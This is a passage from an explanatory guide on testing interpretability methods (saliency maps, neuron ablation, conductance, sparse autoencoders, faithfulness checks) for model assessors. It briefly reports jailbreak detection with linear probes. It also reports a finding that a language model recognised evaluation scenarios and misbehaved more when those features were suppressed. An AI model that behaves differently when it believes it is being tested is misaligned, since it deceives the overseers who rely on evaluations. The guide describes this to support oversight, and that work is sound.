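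Smoothing can also fill in the blank, depending on how much noise the developer adds. With normally distributed noise of 10% of the feature range, the average gradients for D and M are still almost 0. They rise to about 0.3 with 20% noise and 1.9 with 50%. An assessor who saw only the finished heatmaps might think they came from three different models.

### Choices the developer should record

The first choice is which output the heatmap explains. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model the colour of a fire hydrant that was red with a yellow cap. The heatmap for the answer "red" covered the lower part, and the one for "yellow" covered the cap. Software will draw a map for any answer, even one to which the model gives almost no probability. In another test, they altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. Grad-CAM still drew sensible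 heatmaps for the cat and the dog, although their probabilities were almost zero. The researchers present this as a sign of robustness, but someone who saw only those heatmaps would think the network had recognised the animals. The record should therefore give the predicted class and its probability next to the map.

The output may also be a score, a probability or a decision. A class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, so a map of the probability may highlight evidence about those other classes. Gradients can't explain the credit model's decision, because it jumps from approve to decline at a score of 3.5 and is flat everywhere else, so its gradients are zero for all eight applicants. A gradient map has to be computed from the score instead, and it will highlight the new account, which never changes a decision.

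Any method that uses a baseline also needs a reason for choosing it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that Integrated Gradients never highlights pixels that match the baseline's colour, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale are not highlighted. In the article's medical example, a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal but would get an attribution of 0 with an all-zero baseline. Boggust and colleagues warned of the same problem with fractures that appear black on X-rays.

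The alternatives also have faults. A blurred copy of the image tends to give more weight to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise may match the image in places, though averaging over many noisy baselines reduces this problem. A developer could reasonably show the same case with two baselines and let the assessor see what changes.

The colour scale can change the impression as much as the method does. Smilkov and colleagues describe several common adjustments:

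- Dropping minus signs gives clearer pictures of everyday objects, but evidence for and against a class then looks the same. The −4 in the table above would appear as a strong reason for a high score.
- A few pixels often have far larger values than the rest and can leave the map almost black. Capping values at the 99th percentile brings out the other pixels, but hides how extreme the top 1% are.
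- Multiplying the attributions by the image makes the map sharper, partly because the photograph's own edges show through. Pixels with a value of 0 can never appear.

If the software rescales each map's values to use the full range of colours, a weak attribution in one case can look as bright as a strong one in another.

Finally, the assessor needs to know how the developer chose which examples to show. Simonyan and colleagues showed randomly selected test images, which is good practice. Their network's top answer was wrong for 39.7% of the images in a validation set, so a random selection should include maps for images the network got wrong. A developer who picks the most convincing maps by eye will leave those out, probably without meaning to mislead anyone.

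For a model that detects pneumonia, an adequate record might look like this:

| Choice | Example of a record |
|---|---|
| Output | Raw score for "pneumonia", with the predicted probability printed beside each map |
| Baseline | Blurred copy of the X-ray; not black, because black areas carry medical meaning |
| Smoothing | Average of 50 copies, with noise of 15% of the pixel range |
| Colour scale | Separate colours for positive and negative values, capped at the 99th percentile, and the same scale for every case |
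| Cases | 40 drawn at random from the test set, plus 40 drawn at random from the errors |

### Shortcuts that highlighting exposed

Heatmaps have been most convincing for finding shortcuts, patterns that predict the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that was good at recognising horses. The heatmaps highlighted a source tag, a line of text in the corner of many horse photographs. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse".

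Zech and colleagues (2018) found a similar risk in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Pneumonia was much more common in the images from one hospital than in the others, so a network could do well by identifying the hospital. They trained a network to identify it, and it was nearly always right. Its heatmaps highlighted, among other things, the metal marker that staff place in the corner of the image. Because the heatmaps came from this network, they show only that the shortcut was available to the pneumonia networks. But the pneumonia networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, as one would expect if they had used it.

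Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find and correct a gender bias in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. They trained it on the top 250 images for each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but got only 82% right on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM highlighted people's faces and hair. They found that the network was mistaking several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

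The heatmap in that case showed which part of the image the network relied on, but not which feature of that part. A highlighted face could also mean the network relied on glasses, a surgical cap or the person's age. The researchers could identify gender as the feature only because they also looked at the network's errors and counted the training images. An assessor should expect similar checks whenever a developer claims to know what a highlighted region means.

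Text can contain shortcuts too. Sundararajan and colleagues found that their question model treated the name "charles" as a sign that a question needed a yes or no answer. They also found that atoms with different neighbours were getting identical attributions in a chemistry model, because a flaw in the network's design stopped it from using some of the information about those neighbours.

These examples are all successes, so they don't show how often heatmaps miss a shortcut. The shortcuts in the photographs and X-rays were also easy to spot, because they occupied a small area that a person could recognise as irrelevant. If one hospital's scanner produced slightly brighter images, the evidence would be spread over the whole X-ray and no part of the heatmap would stand out.

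### Agreement with an expert's outline

Medical developers often test a heatmap by comparing it with a region outlined by a doctor. In the best-known comparison, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues tested seven highlighting methods against radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists who marked the same images. The gap was widest for conditions that were small or had complicated shapes.

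That is a good reason not to use these heatmaps to show a doctor exactly where a disease is. It is much harder to tell from the result whether the heatmaps explain the model, because a heatmap might have misrepresented the model or correctly shown that it relied on something outside the outline. A coarse Grad-CAM grid would also score badly on a small lesion even if it was centred correctly.

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its fidelity. Plausibility is agreement with what a human expert would point to. Fidelity, which other authors call faithfulness, is agreement with what the model does. In their hypothetical example, a classifier tells sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlighted the background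 would have low plausibility and high fidelity.

A program that always highlighted the lungs, without consulting the model, would agree fairly well with outlines of lung disease. Even perfect agreement therefore isn't evidence that highlights are faithful to the model. Testing faithfulness requires changing the model or the input.

People still confuse a map's fidelity to the model with its agreement with experts. *Propagating Transparency* (Somani, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) lists "high fidelity in medical applications" among the strengths of gradient methods, on the grounds that the maps closely match experts' annotations. An assessor who finds "fidelity" or "accuracy" in a developer's answer should check whether the number comes from comparing the map with the model's behaviour or with experts' annotations.

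Attributions that don't match an object's outline can also be reasonable. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the attributions covered part of the leaf it was sitting on. The leaf is a sensible clue to the species.

### Criteria for heatmaps in medical devices

Lago and colleagues propose four criteria for explanations in medical devices, to be tested in this order:

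1. Consistency: similar inputs get similar explanations. This is close to stability.
2. Plausibility, judged against expert knowledge or a known answer.
3. Fidelity to the model.
4. Usefulness: the explanation helps medical staff do the task better or faster.

The FDA staff also want developers to fill in a card that describes the method, its intended users and task, and the conditions in which it fails. Their research proposal is not an FDA requirement, and it sets no pass marks because they think each application needs its own.

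The researchers tested the first three criteria on two methods related to Grad-CAM, using 150 computer-generated mammograms. Half the images contained one lesion, and the researchers knew exactly where it was because they had generated the images. One of their measures was intersection over union, which divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover together. If a heatmap region and a lesion each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the result is 50/150, or one third.

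Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image noticeably changed the heatmaps, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network and measures the effect, did much better on plausibility than Eigen CAM, which summarises the main patterns in the feature maps. The known lesion positions make this a cleaner test than one based on doctors' outlines, but real mammograms vary more than the study's images, and no doctors used the heatmaps in the study.

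The order is meant to save money, since only methods that pass the first three criteria go on to studies with medical staff. But Lago and colleagues would test plausibility before fidelity, which has a serious drawback. A method could fail for highlighting patient information in the background even when the model relies on that information, which a hospital would need to know. Testing fidelity first would be safer. If a heatmap is faithful but implausible, the developer should investigate the model before rejecting the heatmap.

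## Measuring the importance of neurons

Grad-CAM showed that a network was using people's faces to tell doctors from nurses, but not how it processed those faces. A developer has to examine the neurons between the input and the output to find that out. A checklist question about a network's "important neurons" can refer either to what a neuron responds to or to whether the output depends on it.

In the credit model, h2 responds to new accounts. If the formula multiplied h2 by 0 instead of 3, h2 would respond to new accounts just as strongly, but nobody's score would depend on it. A developer who has only described what each neuron responds to therefore hasn't shown which ones matter.

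### What a neuron responds to

The simplest method is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate a neuron most. For h1, those are the two applicants with both high debt and a missed payment, so that combination is a good description of what activates it.

The description depends on which inputs the developer tries. Suppose everyone in the lender's records with both high debt and a missed payment also has a new account. Every applicant who activates h1 would then have all three features, and the developer could easily conclude that h1 detects new accounts too. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same component in a language model.

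For image networks, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the developer's judgement with a fixed procedure. It treats each filter of a convolutional network as one neuron:

1. Collect images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel.
2. Run the images through the network and mark the places where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%.
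3. Compare the marked places with the labelled pixels for each concept, and give the neuron the concept with the largest overlap.

The measure of overlap is again intersection over union, but with the shared and total areas each summed over all the images. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for a concept if the result is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 100 pixels and 8 of those pixels are in both areas, the result is 8/192, or 0.042. The neuron would count as a lamp detector even though 92% of the pixels it marks aren't part of a lamp. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds gave different numbers of detectors but ranked the networks in the same order. This supports using the method to compare networks, but not relying on one neuron's label.

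Human raters also checked the accuracy of the labels, using neurons for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written ones. In the first layer, which responds to simpler patterns, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method can't give a neuron a label that isn't in the dataset. A developer who used these everyday images on a chest X-ray model would probably find no neurons for lung nodules, even if the model had several.

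### Descriptions written by a language model

A large language model has too many neurons for people to describe, so developers get another language model to do it. This second model usually receives the texts that activate a neuron most and writes a short description of what they have in common.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues devised separate tests for the two meanings of importance. In the input test, a language model reads a description of the neuron and writes five sentences that should activate it and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the average activation is higher for the first group. In the output test, the researchers raise the neuron's activation while the model is writing, and do the same with two other neurons chosen at random. A language model then has to pick the set of texts that matches the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

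Descriptions based on the most activating texts did well on the input test, passing it 85.6% of the time for neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1. They did worse on the output test. For one group of learned features (combinations of neurons, explained below) in Google's Gemma 2, they passed 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for descriptions based on the words that each feature makes more likely. Combining the two kinds of description improved the results on both tests.

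One feature shows why it is useful to examine both the inputs that activate a feature and its effect on the model's output. It was active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance, but it made the model more likely to write about war. Together, these observations suggest that it promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Other researchers have proposed scores for the same purpose. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses one measure that penalises descriptions that are too broad and another that penalises those that are too narrow. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tests a neuron's label in an image network by generating pictures of the named concept and measuring how strongly the neuron responds. *FADE* (2025) includes a score for the neuron's effect on the model's output. The score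 is 0 if changing the neuron never makes the concept more common in the model's texts, and 1 if some setting of the neuron produces the concept every time. An assessor who receives a "faithfulness" score for a neuron's label needs to ask whether it measures the neuron's response to inputs or its effect on outputs, since the SemanticLens score covers only inputs.

### Removing a neuron

Ablation tests whether an output depends on a neuron. The developer fixes the neuron's activation at some value c, leaves the rest of the network alone, and records the change:

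effect of neuron y = F(x) − F(x with y fixed at c)

For the example applicant, h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 1, so h2 is more active. But setting h1 to 0 lowers the score by 8 × 0.5 = 4, while setting h2 to 0 lowers it by 3 × 1 = 3. h1 affects the score more because the formula gives it a larger weight.

A neuron's activation doesn't even have a fixed scale. The lender could change the first neuron to max(0, 10D + 10M − 15) and multiply its activation by 0.8 instead of 8. The activation for this applicant would rise from 0.5 to 5, but every score would stay the same.

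Zero may be an unusual value for a neuron, so some developers replace each activation with its average instead. The average over the eight combinations of features is 0.125 for h1 and 0.5 for h2. Replacing h1 with its average lowers the applicant's score by 8 × (0.5 − 0.125) = 3, and replacing h2 lowers it by 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5.

The replacement value can change the conclusion about the decision. With h1 at 0, the applicant scores 3 and the lender approves the loan. With h1 at 0.125, the applicant scores 4 and the lender still declines. No real applicant has an h1 of 0.125. If the lender fixed h1 at that value for everyone, it would decline all four applicants with new accounts and approve the rest. An assessor should ask what value replaced the neuron's output. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found that averages damaged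 their image networks more than zeros did, and used zeros for their experiments.

The ranking also depends on which cases are used. Over all eight applicants, setting h1 to 0 lowers the average score by 1, and setting h2 to 0 lowers it by 1.5, so h2 now ranks first. But removing h1 changes two decisions, and removing h2 changes none.

### Internal influence and conductance

A network can have thousands of neurons, and removing them one at a time is slow. Gradients offer a shortcut. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, divide a network at one layer. The first part, h, turns an input x into that layer's activations z, and the second part, g, turns those into the output. The internal influence of neuron j is the average gradient of the output with respect to its activation:

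influence of j = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ at h(x)) P(x) dx

P is the set of cases the developer wants to explain, which can be a single photograph or all photographs of cats. The output being explained can also be a comparison between two labels. Leino and colleagues examined why a network labeled a car a "sports car" instead of a "convertible" and found that the most influential filter responded to the car's hard top.

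They tested the measure by keeping only the most influential neurons for a class and discarding the rest of the layer. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaw images. Keeping the best selection of neurons by influence raised this to 71%, while the best selection by activation raised it only to 21%. Across the five classes tested, selecting by influence could match the full network with as few as 1% of the layer's neurons, while selecting by activation required at least half.

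In the credit model, the internal influence is 8 for h1 and 3 for h2 for every applicant. An applicant with no debt and a perfect payment record still gets an 8 for h1, although h1 adds nothing to their score. Internal influence measures how much the model's output would change if a neuron's activation rose slightly, not how much the neuron contributed to that output.

Conductance measures the contribution. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, took Integrated Gradients, which changes a baseline into the real input in small steps, and counted only the part of each attribution that passes through a given neuron y:

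conductance of y = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gave 2 points each to high debt and the missed payment. Both amounts pass through h1, so its conductance is 4. The new account's 3 points pass through h2, so its conductance is 3. A layer's conductances always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, which is 7 here.

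These scores match the results of setting each neuron to 0 because the credit model's last step is a weighted sum and both neurons are 0 at the baseline. If the baseline were instead an applicant with high debt and a missed payment but no new account, h1 would score 0 and h2 would still score 3.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. If a neuron computes −x and the network outputs that number, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1. Since increasing the neuron's activation would raise the output, it seems fairer to say that the two methods measure different things.

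They compared several measures with ablation on 100 photographs, using the ten highest-ranked filters for each:

| Measure | Correlation with the effect of ablation |
|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |

Gradient × activation came first, but Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that this test favours it, because removing one filter at a time is almost the same calculation. When they chose filters to help a simple classifier tell image classes apart, conductance did best overall. With five filters, it gave 68.9% accuracy over four tasks, compared with 56.9% for gradient × activation.

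Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of the network's 5,484, was enough to change its answer. By contrast, removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer for only 5 of the 100 photographs.

Their software for conductance was slow, so they used only 100 photographs. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) gives a faster, equivalent calculation. It multiplies each small change in the neuron's activation along the path by the output's gradient with respect to that activation. For h1, the gradient is always 8 and the activation rises from 0 to 0.5, which again gives 4.

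### Neurons that share a job

Suppose the lender replaces h1 with two identical copies and gives each a weight of 4 instead of 8. The new network gives every possible applicant the same score as before, but the neurons look less important:

| Measure, example applicant | Original h1 | Each copy of h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drop in score when set to 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
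| Drop in score when set to the average | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Internal influence | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Conductance, all-zero baseline | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Removing either copy lowers the score by only 2, so h2 now appears to be the most important neuron. Removing both lowers the score by 4. Conductance has the same problem, although the developer can add the two values after noticing that the neurons belong together.

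This kind of redundancy also occurs in trained networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied a network that classified reviews as positive or negative, and found that a fairly large number of filters mattered for every review. If a developer reports that removing a neuron had little effect, an assessor should ask whether they also removed groups of neurons. Testing every group isn't practical, because even a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs. Developers can instead test groups that respond to similar inputs, or remove more and more neurons in random order.

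Morcos and colleagues removed neurons in random order. They found that networks trained on partly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than those trained on the true labels.

### Neurons that respond to one class

It's tempting to assume that the neurons with the clearest meanings do the most work. Morcos and colleagues tested this in 2018 by measuring how selective each neuron was:

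selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 8/10, or 0.8.

In a small network that classified handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity had almost no relation to the damage caused by removing it (a correlation of 0.095). In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective filters tended to cause less damage.

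In the credit model, if the two classes are approved and declined applicants, h1 has a selectivity of 1 because it is active only for applicants the lender declines. The selectivity of h2 is 0 because half of each class has a new account, but h2 adds more to the average score than h1 does.

Later work complicated the result. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes an earlier study that confirmed it for single neurons. When researchers removed several neurons together, however, they found signs that selectivity helped, perhaps because neurons can compensate for each other. Removing neurons also can't show whether a network needed to become selective, so Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that these networks didn't need selective neurons, and that selectivity sometimes made them worse. *On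 the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter early in training.

These networks processed images, and a class is only one kind of meaning a neuron might represent. Still, examples of neurons that each respond clearly to one thing are not evidence about what a network's outputs depend on.

### Learned features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern over many neurons.

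For example, two neurons could represent three topics with the patterns (1, 0) for tax, (0, 1) for football and (0.7, 0.7) for Portuguese. The first neuron is active for both tax and Portuguese, so removing it would disturb both. The pattern (0.7, 0.7) could also come from a text about both tax and football, but if most texts involve only a few topics, Portuguese is the more likely explanation.

Sparse autoencoders use this preference for few topics to find the patterns. An autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to copy the activations of the first:

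z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

Here x is the list of activations from one layer of the original network, and x̂ is the copy. The list z in the middle is much longer than x, but the last term of the loss penalises nonzero entries, so only a few are active at a time. Explaining (0.7, 0.7) as Portuguese gives a penalty of about 1, while explaining it as tax plus football gives 1.4.

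Each entry in z is a learned feature. Researchers usually call it a feature, but it isn't an input feature like debt. The smallest version of Gemma 2 represents each word or piece of a word with 2,304 numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 learned features on that model. Developers describe learned features with the same methods they use for neurons. Descriptions from an early study included "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

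Developers can also trace how neurons or learned features work together. A circuit is a group of them that does a particular job, along with the connections between them. In the credit model, the path from high debt and missed payments through h1 to the score is a circuit for the decision. To test it, the lender can remove h2, the only neuron outside the circuit. The scores of applicants with new accounts change, but all eight decisions stay the same. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude, a language model, wrote rhyming verse, and found that a feature for a possible rhyming word, "rabbit", was active before Claude began the line.

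### Whether learned features beat simpler methods

Learned features are expensive to produce, so an assessor can reasonably ask what they add. In early 2025, several large comparisons gave disappointing answers.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it, using 500 concepts for each layer tested in two sizes of Gemma 2. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. It subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as a detector. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

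*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covered 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Detectors built on features learned by sparse autoencoders didn't consistently beat simpler ones, even with little data or wrong labels, where the researchers had expected an advantage. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare with.

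Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). A linear probe, a weighted sum of activations with weights learned from labelled examples, was almost perfect even on new kinds of jailbreak. A single feature learned by a sparse autoencoder was much worse. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

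Korznikov and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether the autoencoders find a network's real concepts. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns, and the fourth recovered 43%.

The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These scored almost as well as normal autoencoders on standard tests, including 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily a language model could interpret their features. A developer therefore can't show that learned features are meaningful just by reporting a high interpretability score. The result doesn't prove that the features are meaningless, because the other parts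 of each autoencoder were still trained.

There is also evidence in their favour. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that Wu and colleagues used poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen matched learned features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the best matches and chose a steering strength for each one. On the same benchmark, steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, though prompting still did better.

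Jørgensen and Hansen's method included a filter for features with a strong effect on the output, but leaving it out made little difference. Features chosen because they responded to a topic therefore mostly pushed the output toward that topic. This need not contradict Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who sampled features at random, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches to fairly popular topics. The method also needs labelled examples, which removes one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders.

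*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the results. Most of the failures involved a concept the researchers had already named, for which there are many good methods. The successes involved finding concepts that nobody had specified, such as what makes people click on a headline. Smith and colleagues had a similar success when they used learned features to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether the text ended in brackets, and that a detector could have used the difference as a shortcut. They thought they could probably have found this without an autoencoder, given more time.

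If a checklist item is about whether a model represents an applicant's sex, a linear probe takes less work than learned features and is probably more reliable. Learned features are a reasonable way to search for what else the model might be using. The pneumonia model's use of asthma would call for this kind of search, since nobody knew to look for it. Contests in which teams look for planted faults test such searches more directly. With either method, finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that the output depends on it, so the developer still needs to change the concept's representation and see whether the output changes.

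### Internal measurements before a release

Some developers of large language models now examine internal activations before they release a model. An early example appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks. Researchers looked for learned features whose activity in response to scenarios designed to test the model's behaviour had increased over the course of training. Some of these features seemed to represent the idea that a situation was fake or a test. When the researchers suppressed them, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

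In this assessment, the researchers answered both questions by describing what the features responded to and then changing them to see the effect on behaviour. This also gave information that the test results alone couldn't, since a model that behaves well partly because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use.

A more routine use of linear probes is monitoring models for unsafe behaviour. Smith and colleagues expect this to take little extra compute, because the probes reuse activations the model has already computed. For this use, an assessor mainly needs the probe's error rates on new kinds of request and doesn't need to know what each neuron means.

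Smith and colleagues warn that the average interpretability of a random sample of learned features can mislead, because it ignores how often each feature is active. Suppose 99 features have clear meanings but each is active for one word in 1,000, while one unclear feature is active for every second word. A developer could report that 99% of the features are interpretable, even though the unclear one accounts for about 83% of the activity.

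### What access an assessor needs

An assessor can test input features by submitting different applications, but neuron evidence requires access to the inside of the model. How much access depends on the evidence:

| Evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Most activating inputs and descriptions | Activations for a large, suitable set of inputs |
| Ablation | The ability to change activations while the model runs |
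| Internal influence and conductance | Gradients, which in practice usually means the weights |
| Learned features | Activations for a very large amount of text, or the developer's own autoencoder |
| Changes during training | Saved copies of the model from earlier stages |

A bank's internal validator can often get all of this for a model the bank built. An outside assessor of a commercial language model usually can't, because the company sells access to the outputs and keeps the weights private. The data may be private even when the weights are public. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that finding the texts that most activate a feature can be nearly impossible if they come from private data.

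Most of the published research avoids this problem by using small open models such as Gemma 2, for which Google also released autoencoders. Work on models of that size needs only modest computing power. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on a single data-centre processor. But results from these models don't show what is inside a company's much larger private model.

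Even with the weights, an assessor may be unable to reproduce the developer's list of learned features. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 study in which Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. The assessor therefore needs the developer's autoencoder to check a particular claim, and should train another to see whether the conclusion still holds.

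If the developer refuses to share the model, the assessor can ask to choose the tests and watch the developer run them. For an ablation, the assessor would pick the cases, the replacement value and the output to measure, and include some randomly chosen neurons for comparison. If removing random neurons has about the same effect as removing the "important" ones, the developer's ranking is probably wrong.

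## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Faithfulness is how far an explanation matches the model. A simple way to test it is to compare the neurons a developer calls "important" with randomly chosen ones. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can't reliably tell whether an odd heatmap is the fault of the explanation method or of the model, so looking at the explanation isn't enough.

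One review found 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations without human subjects. It sorted the measures into 41 groups but found no agreed standard. One reason is that there is no known correct explanation to compare against, since a developer who already knew why the model produced an output wouldn't need an explanation. Each of the following tests can expose a particular fault, but passing them doesn't prove that an explanation is right. A provider can also produce misleading explanations, so an assessor should generate the explanations again instead of relying on the provider's copies.

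### Repeating the explanation

The easiest test is for stability. The assessor generates explanations for the same case perhaps 20 times with different random seeds, then for slightly altered versions of the case, and compares the results. Two common measures are the rank correlation between the explanations and the share of top-ranked features they have in common.

LIME's explanations are often unstable when the random seed changes, because the random sample changes too. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues warn in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) that a feature's weight can differ between runs in size or sign. A lender might tell an applicant that debt had counted against them, then run LIME again and tell them it had helped.

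The assessor should alter the input in ways that keep the model's output about the same and produce cases that resemble real ones. Vascotto and colleagues generate altered cases that follow the patterns in the data, because explanations tend to vary more on unrealistic cases.

An explanation can fail this test and still be accurate. Suppose the credit model accepts debt values between 0 and 1, and an applicant has a missed payment but no new account. At a debt value of 0.49, the score and its gradient with respect to debt are both 0. At 0.51, the score is only 0.08, but the gradient is 8. The explanation changes abruptly because the model's slope does, and a developer should report the abrupt change instead of smoothing it away.

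A stable explanation can also be wrong. A program that named debt as the main reason for every decision by every model would get a perfect stability score.

It may be unreasonable to expect a ranking of features to stay the same after retraining, because a faithful ranking has to change if the new model relies on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. For example, if retraining replaced the formula 4D + 3N with the equally accurate 4M + 3N, a faithful ranking could stay the same only if it didn't rank debt (D) against missed payments (M).

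### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and made a new heatmap at each stage. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

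A method fails if its heatmaps hardly change. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed the first test even when all the weights were random, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using any model. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests.

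After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map, but the signs of the attributions had changed. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included. An assessor who looked only at a map without signs could easily miss the change.

The lender could try this on the credit model by replacing the weights 8 and 3 in the last step with 2 and −5. For the example applicant, the Integrated Gradients scores with an all-zero baseline would change from 2, 2 and 3 to 0.5, 0.5 and −5, so the method would pass. A method that gave 1 point to every feature the applicant had would fail, because it would produce 1, 1 and 1 both times.

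*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) later showed problems with using the test to rank methods. Random noise gets an excellent score because two noisy maps have little in common, and part of a faithful map may have to stay the same. For example, the first neuron is inactive for the applicant with high debt and a new account but no missed payment, so the gradients for D and M are 0 whatever weights the last step uses.

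Some networks have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, its outputs often stayed similar to the originals, so a faithful explanation should stay similar too. In their occlusion test, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it had failed the randomisation test.

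The choice of task also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on specially designed tasks, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed.

A heatmap that stays the same after someone randomises every weight in a model doesn't match the model, unless the outputs have stayed the same too. Randomising the weights is a good way to catch that fault, but a larger change in the heatmap doesn't mean a better explanation.

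### Deleting and inserting the top-ranked parts

Deletion tests a ranking by removing the parts of an input in order, from most to least important, and recording the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. Insertion starts from a baseline and adds the parts in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. For an input with d parts and a model F:

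deletion score = (1/d) Σ F(input without its i top-ranked parts)

insertion score = (1/d) Σ F(baseline plus the i top-ranked parts)

Both sums run from i = 1 to d. Each score is roughly the area under a curve, and a good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

For the example applicant and an all-zero baseline, debt and the missed payment are interchangeable, so there are only three different rankings to compare:

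| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
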